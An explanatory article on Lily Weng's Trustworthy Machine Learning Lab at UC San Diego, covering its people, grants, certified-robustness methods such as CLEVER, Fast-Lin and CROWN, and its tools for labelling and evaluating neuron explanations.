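# Lily Weng's Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab at UC San Diego

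## The lab, its people and its funding

The Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab is a research group at the University of California San Diego, led by Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, an assistant professor in the university's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute. The group focuses on two weaknesses of deep neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current artificial intelligence. A tiny change to the input can make a network give a wrong answer, so Weng and her students look for mathematical proofs that a particular network will keep its answer under small changes. Networks are also hard to understand, because they compute each answer through millions or billions of arithmetic steps whose intermediate numbers mean nothing to a person. To address this, the group writes software that describes the inside of a network in ordinary words, and builds networks whose predictions depend on named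 properties from the start.

### Weng's career

Weng trained as an electrical engineer. According to *Lily Weng*, her faculty profile at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, she received her bachelor's and master's degrees from National Taiwan University in 2011 and 2013, and her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2020. Her adviser at MIT was Luca Daniel. An early version of her website, *Welcome to Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng's Homepage!*, lists projects on microwave circuits and on uncertainty in silicon photonics (chips that carry light) alongside her work on neural networks. Research on uncertainty in chips examines how much small manufacturing variations affect a chip's behavior, and much of her later work similarly examines how much small changes to a network's input affect its output.

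A biography from IEEE GRSS, an engineering society for remote sensing, places the doctorate in August 2020. It adds a year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which the university and the company run jointly, and internships at Google DeepMind, IBM Research and Mitsubishi Electric Research Lab. Counting forward from those dates, the San Diego lab most likely began in 2021. (Weng is a different person from Lilian Weng, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024.)

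### Some basic ideas

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and nobody decides in advance what any one neuron will respond to. In a network that sorts holiday photos, one neuron might have a high activation whenever the picture contains a dog and an activation near zero otherwise. In image networks, researchers often use "neuron" for a whole channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. They then reduce the resulting grid of numbers to one number, for instance by averaging.

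An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, if an attacker shifts the brightness of each pixel in a photo of a stop sign in the right pattern, by amounts too small to see, a network that recognized the sign before may output "speed limit". If f is the network and x the photo, the attacker wants a change δ of size at most ε for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). If a defender tries many attacks and finds no such δ, that is some evidence that the network is robust, but a cleverer attacker may still succeed. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a mathematical proof that no δ of size at most ε changes the network's answer.

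The lab's other work relies on concepts, which are properties that a person can name and that an input has or lacks. Engineers Ireland gives the example of a clinician who suggests "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as concepts for reading a medical image. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of such concepts and then predicts from those scores alone, so a doctor can check which concepts produced the diagnosis.

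For years, connecting words to pictures meant paying people to label images. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, offers a way around that cost. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, raising the score for true pairs and lowering it for mismatched ones. For a photo of a birthday cake, "a cake with candles" should score higher than "a parked bicycle", even though nobody ever labeled that photo. Any phrase can serve as a label, but CLIP's mistakes carry over into whatever a researcher builds on its scores.

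Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network's internal parts compute its outputs. In a network that recognizes cars, a researcher might find one neuron that activates for wheels and another for windows, then trace the weights through which a later neuron combines them. This is harder when a single neuron activates for unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

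Researchers often turn to a sparse autoencoder at that point. This is a second network that takes a layer's activations h, perhaps a thousand numbers, and re-expresses them as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero for any given input. From z it then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activations. One standard version keeps the following quantity small during training:

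‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. A musician does something similar when hearing a chord and writing down its few notes. But the formula doesn't force each feature to match an idea a person would recognize, so the features need explanations just as neurons do.

### Two lines of research

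Weng described the lab's program in a talk for new faculty at the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024) divides the work into robust and interpretable machine learning, which Weng calls "two vital components towards trustworthy deep learning".

She names three papers under robustness. CLEVER (2018) estimates how large a change a network can withstand, without relying on any particular attack. CNN-Cert (2019) certifies the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and SingleProp (2021) is a faster way to train robust networks. She dates this work from 2017, midway through her doctorate. By the dates above, all three papers come from her time at MIT or her year at MIT-IBM, so the core of her robustness work predates the lab. She also mentions later extensions in the talk, covering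 "semantic" changes such as rotating a picture, agents that learn by trial and error, and conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

Weng did the interpretability half of her work at UC San Diego. She objects that earlier tools required people to inspect neurons by hand or annotate images densely with concepts, and could only detect concepts from a fixed list that was expensive to extend. She offers two 2023 papers in response. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to label neurons automatically, and the Label-free Concept Bottleneck Model works without human concept labels.

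Industry has praised both halves, sometimes excessively. When Intel (2024) announced an award to Weng, it wrote that she had "pioneered the field of robust machine learning". But researchers had described adversarial examples in neural networks by 2013, about four years before her first work on them. The announcement's narrower claim that she developed fast and provable robustness certificates is easier to defend.

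### Students and collaborators

In this field, the first author of a paper usually did most of the work and the last is usually the supervisor. The student with the longest record is Tuomas Oikarinen, who earned his undergraduate degree at MIT before starting his doctorate. His *Publications* page lists him as first author of CLIP-Dissect, the Label-free Concept Bottleneck Model and a 2021 paper on robust reinforcement learning (RADIAL-RL). He also shared first authorship with J. Lee on a 2023 workshop paper about using language models to explain neurons in other language models. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which deals with neurons that respond to several concepts at once. On his homepage, *Tuomas Oikarinen*, he says he aims to develop scalable ways to understand deep learning and is especially interested in using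 them to make networks safer.

Divyansh Srivastava led *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), which extended the lab's work on robustness to neuron explanations, a kind of tool the lab itself develops, and found them brittle. He then worked with Ge Yan on VLG-CBM, a concept bottleneck model that uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible in the image. Weng presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024.

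Two other students have applied concept bottlenecks beyond image classification. Chung-En Sun is first author of *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024). Akshay Kulkarni is first author of a 2025 paper, with Yan, Sun and Oikarinen, that adds concept bottlenecks to trained image generators. dblp also lists Nicholas Bai and Anvita Srinivas as first authors of papers on describing neurons in vision models. The group is small, and the same names recur across most of its projects. The lab publishes much of the resulting software on the code-sharing site GitHub, including CLIP-Dissect, a bottleneck toolkit for language models and a framework for testing neuron explanations.

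Weng's outside collaborators reflect her years in Massachusetts. Daniel and another MIT professor, Alexandre Megretski, co-wrote the reinforcement learning paper with Oikarinen. Oikarinen also wrote the Label-free Concept Bottleneck Model paper with Subhro Das and Lam Nguyen of IBM.

The lab also recruits from Weng's first university, National Taiwan University. An internship listing there, *Lily Weng*, is open to students from third-year undergraduate to doctoral level. Applicants should have strong programming skills and commit to at least a year, with the goal of publishing at a leading international conference. The listed research directions are automated interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI safety.

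### Grants and awards

Bruch's article *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand* lists three US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants that supported the work on VLG-CBM. Grant 2107189 comes from the NSF's division for computing and communication foundations, and grants 2313105 and 2430539 from its division for information and intelligent systems. The first two digits of an NSF grant number give the fiscal year of the proposal, so the proposals date from 2021, 2023 and 2024.

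The last of them funds a project titled "Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning: Interpretable Neural Network models with Robustness Guarantees". Weng is its only principal investigator. According to UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, many current methods explain a decision by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered, such as pixels in an image, but give little insight into how the model processed them. Weng proposes both networks that are interpretable by design and an automated framework that explains the model itself through text concepts.

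The announcement lists three objectives for the project: more transparent decisions, easier debugging, and safer use of AI in high-stakes settings, where someone may need to intervene in time. The project's title also includes a robustness guarantee, which is not among the three. Meeting these objectives with such a guarantee would be valuable if Weng's team achieves it, because an explanation that flips when a few pixels change is of little use to a doctor, and Srivastava's 2023 results suggest that this is a real risk.

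Weng received two awards for early-career faculty in 2024. The Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute (2024) announced on July 1 that she had become a Hellman Fellow, which provides unrestricted one-time money to faculty who do not yet have tenure. UC San Diego's *30 Years of Critical Funding for Junior Faculty* puts the total for that year's 21 fellows at about $928,000, an average of about $44,000 each, though individual amounts may have differed. Intel also chose Weng as one of eight winners of its Rising Star Faculty Award. Another winner, the mechanical engineer Tiwei Wei, received a one-time $50,000, according to Purdue University's *Tiwei Wei receives Intel's 2024 Rising Star Faculty Award*, so Weng's award was probably of similar size. Awards of this size can help pay for a student or some equipment, but they would not sustain a research group for long.

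*Lily Weng*, a short biography from Stanford Data Science, also lists an academic award from the chip maker Nvidia and another from the Army Research Laboratory (ARL). Bruch reports that the team ran its VLG-CBM work on two supercomputers, Delta at the University of Illinois and Expanse in San Diego, with computing time from ACCESS, an NSF program that allots researchers time on national supercomputers.

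### The Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence

Weng's newest role involves AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions toward a goal with limited human direction. On October 28, 2026, the university launched the Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence, a partnership that joins data science and computing with the arts and humanities. Fox, in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*, describes its first two initiatives. Mikhail Belkin and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen lead the one on alignment and society, which will study topics including how to evaluate a system that may outperform its evaluators. Weng co-leads the other, on evaluating agents, with Tauhidur Rahman and Haojian Jin of her institute and Rose Yu of the computer science department.

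Her group of four intends to develop independent methods for measuring agents' reliability and performance, and the center plans an open-source testbed for such assessments. Certifying an image classifier involves a proof about small changes to one picture, which has no obvious counterpart for a system that takes dozens of actions in a changing environment. It is unclear how many of the lab's existing methods will carry over to agents.

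The center starts with $1 million over three years and $250,000 in shared computing resources. This money is for the center, including both of its initiatives, and does not count as funding for Weng's lab. The institute's parent school, until recently called the School of Computing, Information and Data Sciences, is now the Halıcıoğlu School of Data Science and Computing. The institute is still called the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute.

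## Proving that a network resists small changes to its input

Weng shares credit for her robustness work at MIT. Huan Zhang, who was first at UC Davis and later at UCLA during that time, contributed equally to the three 2018 papers on which the later work builds. Luca Daniel and Cho-Jui Hsieh co-wrote all three.

The goal in all the papers is to find, for a given network and input, the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. An attack gives an upper bound on that size. If a change of size 0.6 fools the network, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.6. A guarantee requires a lower bound, a size below which no change alters the answer. Researchers measure size in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes.

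### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the network's margin. If the network gives class c the highest score for a photo x₀, and an attacker wants it to answer j instead, the margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

and the attacker succeeds once g falls to zero. Suppose that g never changes faster than L per unit of distance anywhere within a distance R of the photo. Then no change smaller than

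min( g(x₀) / L, R )

can produce the answer j. With a margin of 3 and a steepest slope of 10, for example, the attacker has to move at least 0.3. This much is a theorem.

L is hard to find. A photo from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can search a region with that many dimensions exhaustively. CLEVER therefore estimates L from samples. It picks 1,024 random points near the photo, computes the gradient of g at each (the direction and steepness of its fastest change), and keeps the largest steepness. It does this 500 times, computing about half a million gradients for one photo and one wrong answer.

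The true maximum is probably larger than any of the 500 recorded values, so CLEVER estimates it using extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods bigger than any on record. Under this theory, the maxima of large samples, if they settle into a pattern at all, follow one of three families of curves. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a curve from this family to the 500 maxima and uses its upper end as L.

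For the image classifier Inception-v3, with wrong answers picked at random, the average ℓ2 score was 0.47. A strong attack needed changes averaging 0.60, so the average score was below the average attack, as it should be for a lower limit. But in one set of tests on Inception-v3, the score for 25% of the photos was larger than a change that had already fooled the network, so it was wrong as a lower limit for those photos. Weng and colleagues report that the overshoot was fairly small, and that the error rate on two other large networks was at most 4%.

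Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain raised a more basic objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). He described an ordinary, fragile network with every pixel rounded to one of 255 levels before the network receives it. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, but it makes the output change in steps. A random sample almost certainly lands on the flat part of a step, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER treats the function as constant and gives the fragile network an excellent score.

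The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't apply to functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with ramps so narrow that random sampling would almost never hit one. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients stop being informative but the network stays as vulnerable as before. Gradient masking can also happen by accident, when a computer rounds a very small gradient down to zero. Goodfellow concluded that an estimate of a bound, such as CLEVER's, should not be treated as a bound.

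Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the tool is for designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can keep the rounding when running the network but ignore it when computing gradients, since a rounded image is almost the same as the original. The researchers tested this on a 121-layer network with two masking steps (coarser colors and JPEG compression). The average score against the easiest wrong answer was 0.142 without masking, and 0.102 and 0.115 with it, so masking no longer inflated the score.

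This deals with the staircase only if the designer knows it is there. Goodfellow had already allowed that an informed user might get reasonable estimates that way. He also complained that CLEVER does not flag masking the user is unaware of, and the reply includes no test for it. According to the reply, the problem is less likely when CLEVER samples many points and uses the scores before the final step that turns them into probabilities. CLEVER is best read as a useful estimate for a network whose gradients are known to be sound, not as a proof.

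### Fast-Lin: enclosing each neuron between two lines

Weng and Zhang were already working on proofs. Each neuron in the networks they studied applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), so it is either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. An exact verifier has to account for the combinations of on and off, and their number can double with each neuron whose state is uncertain. Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours to check one input to a network with 300 neurons.

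Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that the size of the smallest harmful change is, in general, hard even to approximate well. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always estimate this size, measured as the sum of all pixel changes, to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Their algorithm Fast-Lin therefore computes a lower limit that is always valid but may be well below the true value.

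Take a neuron whose input z lies somewhere between −1 and 2. Its output follows a bent line, flat up to zero and then rising to 2. Fast-Lin encloses the bend between two parallel straight lines:

(2/3)z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (2/3)(z + 1)

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent one, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. The lines are 2/3 apart vertically over a width of 3, so the area between them is 2. A neuron that is certainly on or certainly off doesn't need these two lines, because its output is already a straight line.

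Fast-Lin works backward from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. To find a lower bound on the margin, the algorithm replaces each activation with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and the algorithm repeats the replacement until only the pixels are left. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the minimum of the final sum is its value at the original photo minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

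The lines for each neuron depend on the range of its input, so the algorithm first computes those ranges by the same method, layer by layer, starting with the first. If the lowest possible margin is above zero, the network is provably safe at that ε. The algorithm then tries larger and smaller values of ε to find the largest one at which it can prove the network safe. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure in a different way.

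Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on networks small enough for both. On one of these, with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex found that the smallest harmful change averaged 0.078 in the ℓ∞ norm. Fast-Lin proved the network safe against changes up to 0.031, and CLEVER estimated the smallest harmful change at 0.043. CLEVER's figure was closer, but confirming that required the exact result from Reluplex. Fast-Lin was also 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve a series of linear programs (optimization problems with straight-line constraints), though the limits it proved were usually about 10% lower.

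### CROWN: choosing a better line

CROWN, from later the same year, lets the two lines have different slopes. Any lower line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use slope 1 if the input range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise. For the neuron with inputs from −1 to 2, the lower line is then z itself, and the area between the lines shrinks from 2 to 1.5.

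A toy network shows why this matters. Let a₁ = max(0, z) be the activation of that neuron, and let a second neuron receive z + 1. This is never negative, so its activation is a₂ = z + 1. Suppose the margin is

g = a₁ − a₂ + 1.5

The lowest value g can take is 0.5, so the network is safe. Knowing only that a₁ lies between 0 and 2 and a₂ between 0 and 3 guarantees only that g ≥ −1.5. Fast-Lin's lower line gives g ≥ 0.5 − z/3, which is about −0.17 at z = 2, so its proof narrowly fails. CROWN's line gives g ≥ 0.5, which proves the network is safe and matches the true minimum. A failed proof, like Fast-Lin's here, doesn't mean that an attack exists.

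CROWN chooses its line by a rule of thumb, though, and that line is lower than Fast-Lin's when z is negative. If the margin were a₁ + 0.8, Fast-Lin's line would prove the network safe, but CROWN's would not.

Zhang and colleagues report that on larger networks the rule gives certified sizes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, but takes about 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to run. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, by using tangents and chords as the two lines. It takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

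The certified sizes were still small. For a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photos, CROWN's average was 0.0017 in the ℓ∞ norm, where the full brightness range is 1. That is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is 0.0039. The attacks that Weng and colleagues ran on the same network needed changes of about 0.022, some 13 times larger. The true value is somewhere in between, but CROWN's linear bounds alone can't determine where.

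Part of the gap comes from how the network is trained. Weng and colleagues also ran Fast-Lin on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The average certified size was 0.022 after normal training and 0.173 after adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. This nearly eightfold increase suggested training networks to improve the bounds. SingleProp does this with an approximation of the bounds and, according to Weng, trains up to 13.5 times faster than earlier such methods. CNN-Cert extends the line method to the convolution, pooling and residual blocks of modern image networks.

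A certificate covers only one input, one way of measuring change and one limit on the size of that change. It holds whether or not the network's original answer was correct.

### α,β-CROWN and the verification competition

CROWN's main descendant is α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team that Zhang now leads at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Weng is not on the 2025 team. The α part replaces CROWN's rule of thumb for the slopes with gradient ascent, which adjusts the bounds until they are as tight as the program can make them.

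The β part handles splitting. For the neuron with inputs from −1 to 2, the program can consider the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. In each case the ReLU is exactly a straight line, so the area between the bounds drops to zero. Every split creates more cases, so the program splits only where necessary and discards each case once it is proved. Enough splits can close the gap that CROWN leaves, but the running time may still grow exponentially.

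Researchers compare such programs at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. In 2025 a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks α,β-CROWN first of seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and other members of the α,β-CROWN team, reports that the tool won every year from 2021 to 2025. The tool again entered every benchmark in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists CROWN first among the works α,β-CROWN builds on.

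The method has also reached commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the verifier from MATLAB on networks that advise aircraft on steering to avoid collisions. These networks are tiny by current standards. The line method has lasted best of all Weng's work before San Diego, though much of its present strength comes from later additions by Zhang and others.

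### Agents under attack

RADIAL-RL, the 2021 method from Oikarinen, Weng and others, uses output bounds to train agents that play games. Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision per image, such an agent makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects what it sees next.

In deep Q-learning, a common way to train them, the network gives every possible action y in a situation s a score Q(s, y), which estimates the total reward to come. The agent takes the action a with the highest score. By altering the pixels on the screen, an attacker can shift the scores until a bad action comes out on top. During training, RADIAL-RL computes a lower and an upper limit for each score under every change up to size ε. It does so with plain ranges, like those that gave −1.5 in the toy network, because they are cheap enough to compute at every step. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

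L = κ·L_standard + (1 − κ)·L_adv

L_adv = Σ_y max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) · max(0, Q_upper(s, y) − Q_lower(s, a) + η)

Here κ sets the balance between ordinary performance and robustness, and η adds a safety margin. The first factor in L_adv is how much worse y is than the best action, and the second is how much the two actions' possible scores overlap. In a driving game, the loss would barely penalize a possible mix-up between two equally good lanes but would heavily penalize a possible mix-up between braking and accelerating.

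The paper also proposes the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which estimates the lowest total reward an attacker could force. Checking every sequence of actions that an attacker could force takes exponentially long, so the method follows only one, in which the agent always takes the lowest-scoring action that the bounds leave possible. The result is not a guaranteed minimum, because the action that looks worst at each step may not lead to the lowest total. In tests on Atari games, simulated robots and games with randomly generated levels, RADIAL agents held up better under attack than agents trained with earlier robustness methods.

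Chung-En Sun, Sicun Gao and Weng took a different approach in *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), using randomized smoothing. A smoothed system adds random noise to its input many times and combines the answers. For a classifier that takes a majority vote, if the winning answer has probability p above one half, it cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With p = 0.84, the distance is about σ. The system has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also applies only to the system with the noise, not to the bare network.

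Noise makes an agent play worse, and earlier smoothed agents earned low rewards even when nobody attacked them. Sun, Gao and Weng trained agents to cope with the noise. Under the strongest attack, these agents earned on average more than twice the reward of either earlier smoothed agents or earlier robustly trained ones. The comparison included a new attack designed for smoothed agents, which lowered their rewards nearly twice as effectively as existing attacks.

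### A defense that gives no certificate

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), Akshay Kulkarni and Weng connect robustness to the lab's work on interpretability. Without retraining the network, they rank its neurons by how much each one matters for each class. For each image, the defense keeps the neurons that matter for the class in question and masks the others, which leaves an attack fewer ways to change the answer.

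On networks that already had robust training, accuracy under attack rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain is modest, but it requires little extra computation.

Kulkarni and Weng measured these gains by running attacks, including adaptive ones that take the defense into account. They did not certify the gains, so a better attack could still undo them. One of the two ranking methods also relies on CLIP-Dissect, so it may share the brittleness of neuron labels.

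## Describing what individual neurons respond to

Before CLIP-Dissect, the standard way to label neurons automatically was Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people marked the pixels belonging to each concept on a fixed list. For each neuron, the method finds the regions where the activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with those people marked as, say, "wheel". It measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. If the neuron's regions cover 100 squares, the wheels cover 120, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/160, or 0.375. Network Dissection counts anything above 0.04 as a match. It can find only concepts that people have marked, which was one of Weng's objections to earlier tools.

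### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the marked pixels with CLIP's scores. Their program takes a network, any set of unlabeled images as the probing dataset, and any list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image against every word, which gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.
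2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records each neuron's activation for each one. For a channel, this is the average over the picture.
3. For each neuron, the program picks the word whose column best matches the neuron's activations.

The choice of matching formula makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tried several on the output neurons of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the 1,000 class names as candidates. Cosine similarity found the right name for only 10% of the neurons, averaged over four probing datasets, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The formula they settled on, SoftWPMI, found 77%. It gives word t the score

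Σᵢ log[1 + mᵢ(p(t|xᵢ) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Here p(t|xᵢ) is CLIP's probability that word t fits image xᵢ, and mᵢ is the chance that the image is typical of the neuron. The program sets mᵢ to 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, lowers it gradually to 0.97 for the hundredth, and sets it to 0 for all the others, so they add nothing to the sum. The last term penalizes words that fit the typical images of many neurons in the layer.

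Suppose a neuron has two typical images, both of huskies, and CLIP gives each a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "husky". Multiplying over the two images gives 0.25 for "dog" and 0.09 for "husky", so "dog" is ahead. But suppose this product averages 0.05 for "dog" and 0.001 for "husky" over all the layer's neurons. When λ is 1, the last term divides by these averages, which gives 5 for "dog" and 90 for "husky", so the neuron's label is "husky".

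Most neurons inside a network have no known correct label, but each output neuron stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. In a network that recognizes scenes from the Places365 collection, CLIP-Dissect correctly labeled 58.05% of the output neurons that could be checked, compared with 43.82% for Network Dissection. Both methods used Broden's images and concept list, but only Network Dissection also used its pixel labels. CLIP-Dissect labeled five layers of ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours.

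The method could also name things that were missing from the probing images. Using a collection with no pictures of birds, it correctly labeled the neuron for the little blue heron from photos of dolphins and dinosaurs. Oikarinen and Weng judged the label a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. They note that the method ignores where in the picture a neuron activates, and that a single word can't describe what some neurons do.

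### Longer and weighted descriptions

Two later methods from the lab describe neurons with more than single words. Describe-and-Dissect uses pretrained language models to write a detailed description of the images that activate a neuron most. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. That sum predicts an activation of 3 for a photo of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for the two together. The method learns the weights from a dataset's class labels or from the scores of SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP.

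Extra concepts make the predictions more accurate. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP to identify which images contained each concept and measured how well the explanations predicted real activations. For the version of Linear Explanations that learns from class labels, the correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of about four. However, a longer sum is harder to read and takes more work to check because every concept needs its own labels.

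### How to tell a good explanation from a bad one

Researchers had been grading neuron explanations in many different ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that the methods in 19 studies all compare how strongly each input activates the neuron with whether that input contains the concept named in the explanation. The studies differ mainly in the formula, or metric, they use for this comparison, and the paper tested 18 such metrics.

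They illustrate the problem with a neuron that activates only for pets. The probing dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The first three activate the neuron. Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. IoU here is calculated from whole images instead of areas.

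| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because all three images that activate the neuron show animals, even though the neuron stays inactive for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", even though each describes only some of the activating images. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other label.

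Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this into two tests for metrics. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept to random inputs until it has twice as many labels, which makes the explanation too broad. To pass, a metric had to give a noticeably lower score after the change for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

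Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in 5 of 10,000 images, wrongly labeling 5 more images with it lowers accuracy by only 0.0005, even though half the images with that label are now mislabeled.

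Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test. The most common kind of user study, including the one for CLIP-Dissect, has the same weakness because it effectively measures recall. It shows people the images that activate a neuron most and asks whether the explanation fits. The raters never see animals that don't activate the neuron, such as a bear, so they have no reason to reject "animal" as too broad. Correlation also failed when half the sample came from the strongest activations, a shortcut that Oikarinen and colleagues trace to influential work on language models. Results for WPMI, a simpler version of CLIP-Dissect's matching formula, were inconclusive because it passed with some settings and failed with others.

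Passing both tests doesn't prove that a metric is good. The three researchers also measured how reliably each metric scored correct explanations above wrong ones, using neurons whose correct concept they knew. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, and recall scored 0.67.

### A cheaper study with human raters

Using correlation in a human study is expensive because people have to check for the concept in images that don't activate the neuron as well as in those that do. With three raters per image, labeling the whole probing dataset for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600. The crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated 1,000 explanations, from five explanation methods applied to 200 neurons, for $720. The team estimated that reaching the same accuracy with the usual evaluation methods would have cost $108,000.

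Most of the saving comes from importance sampling, which cut the number of labels by a factor of about 30. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 will probably contain none of them. The team used SigLIP to estimate which images contain the concept, and favored images where both the estimate and the activation were far from average. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts for one twentieth as much, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result.

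The rest of the savings comes from handling the raters' mistakes. In a trial on five neurons with clear concepts, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that error rate, if a concept appears in 1% of images, Bayes' rule gives only a 6% chance that it is present after one rater answers "yes", and 31% after two do. If SigLIP's initial estimate was 50%, two "yes" answers raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimate as the starting point cut the cost by another factor of five.

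The comparison included two methods from outside the lab. INVERT matches neurons to class labels, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test its guesses. The team ran all five on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, and allowed each method one description per neuron. The scores are average correlations, with 1 as the maximum:

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ResNet-50, ratings and SigLIP | ViT-B-16, ratings only | ViT-B-16, ratings and SigLIP | Average |
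|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

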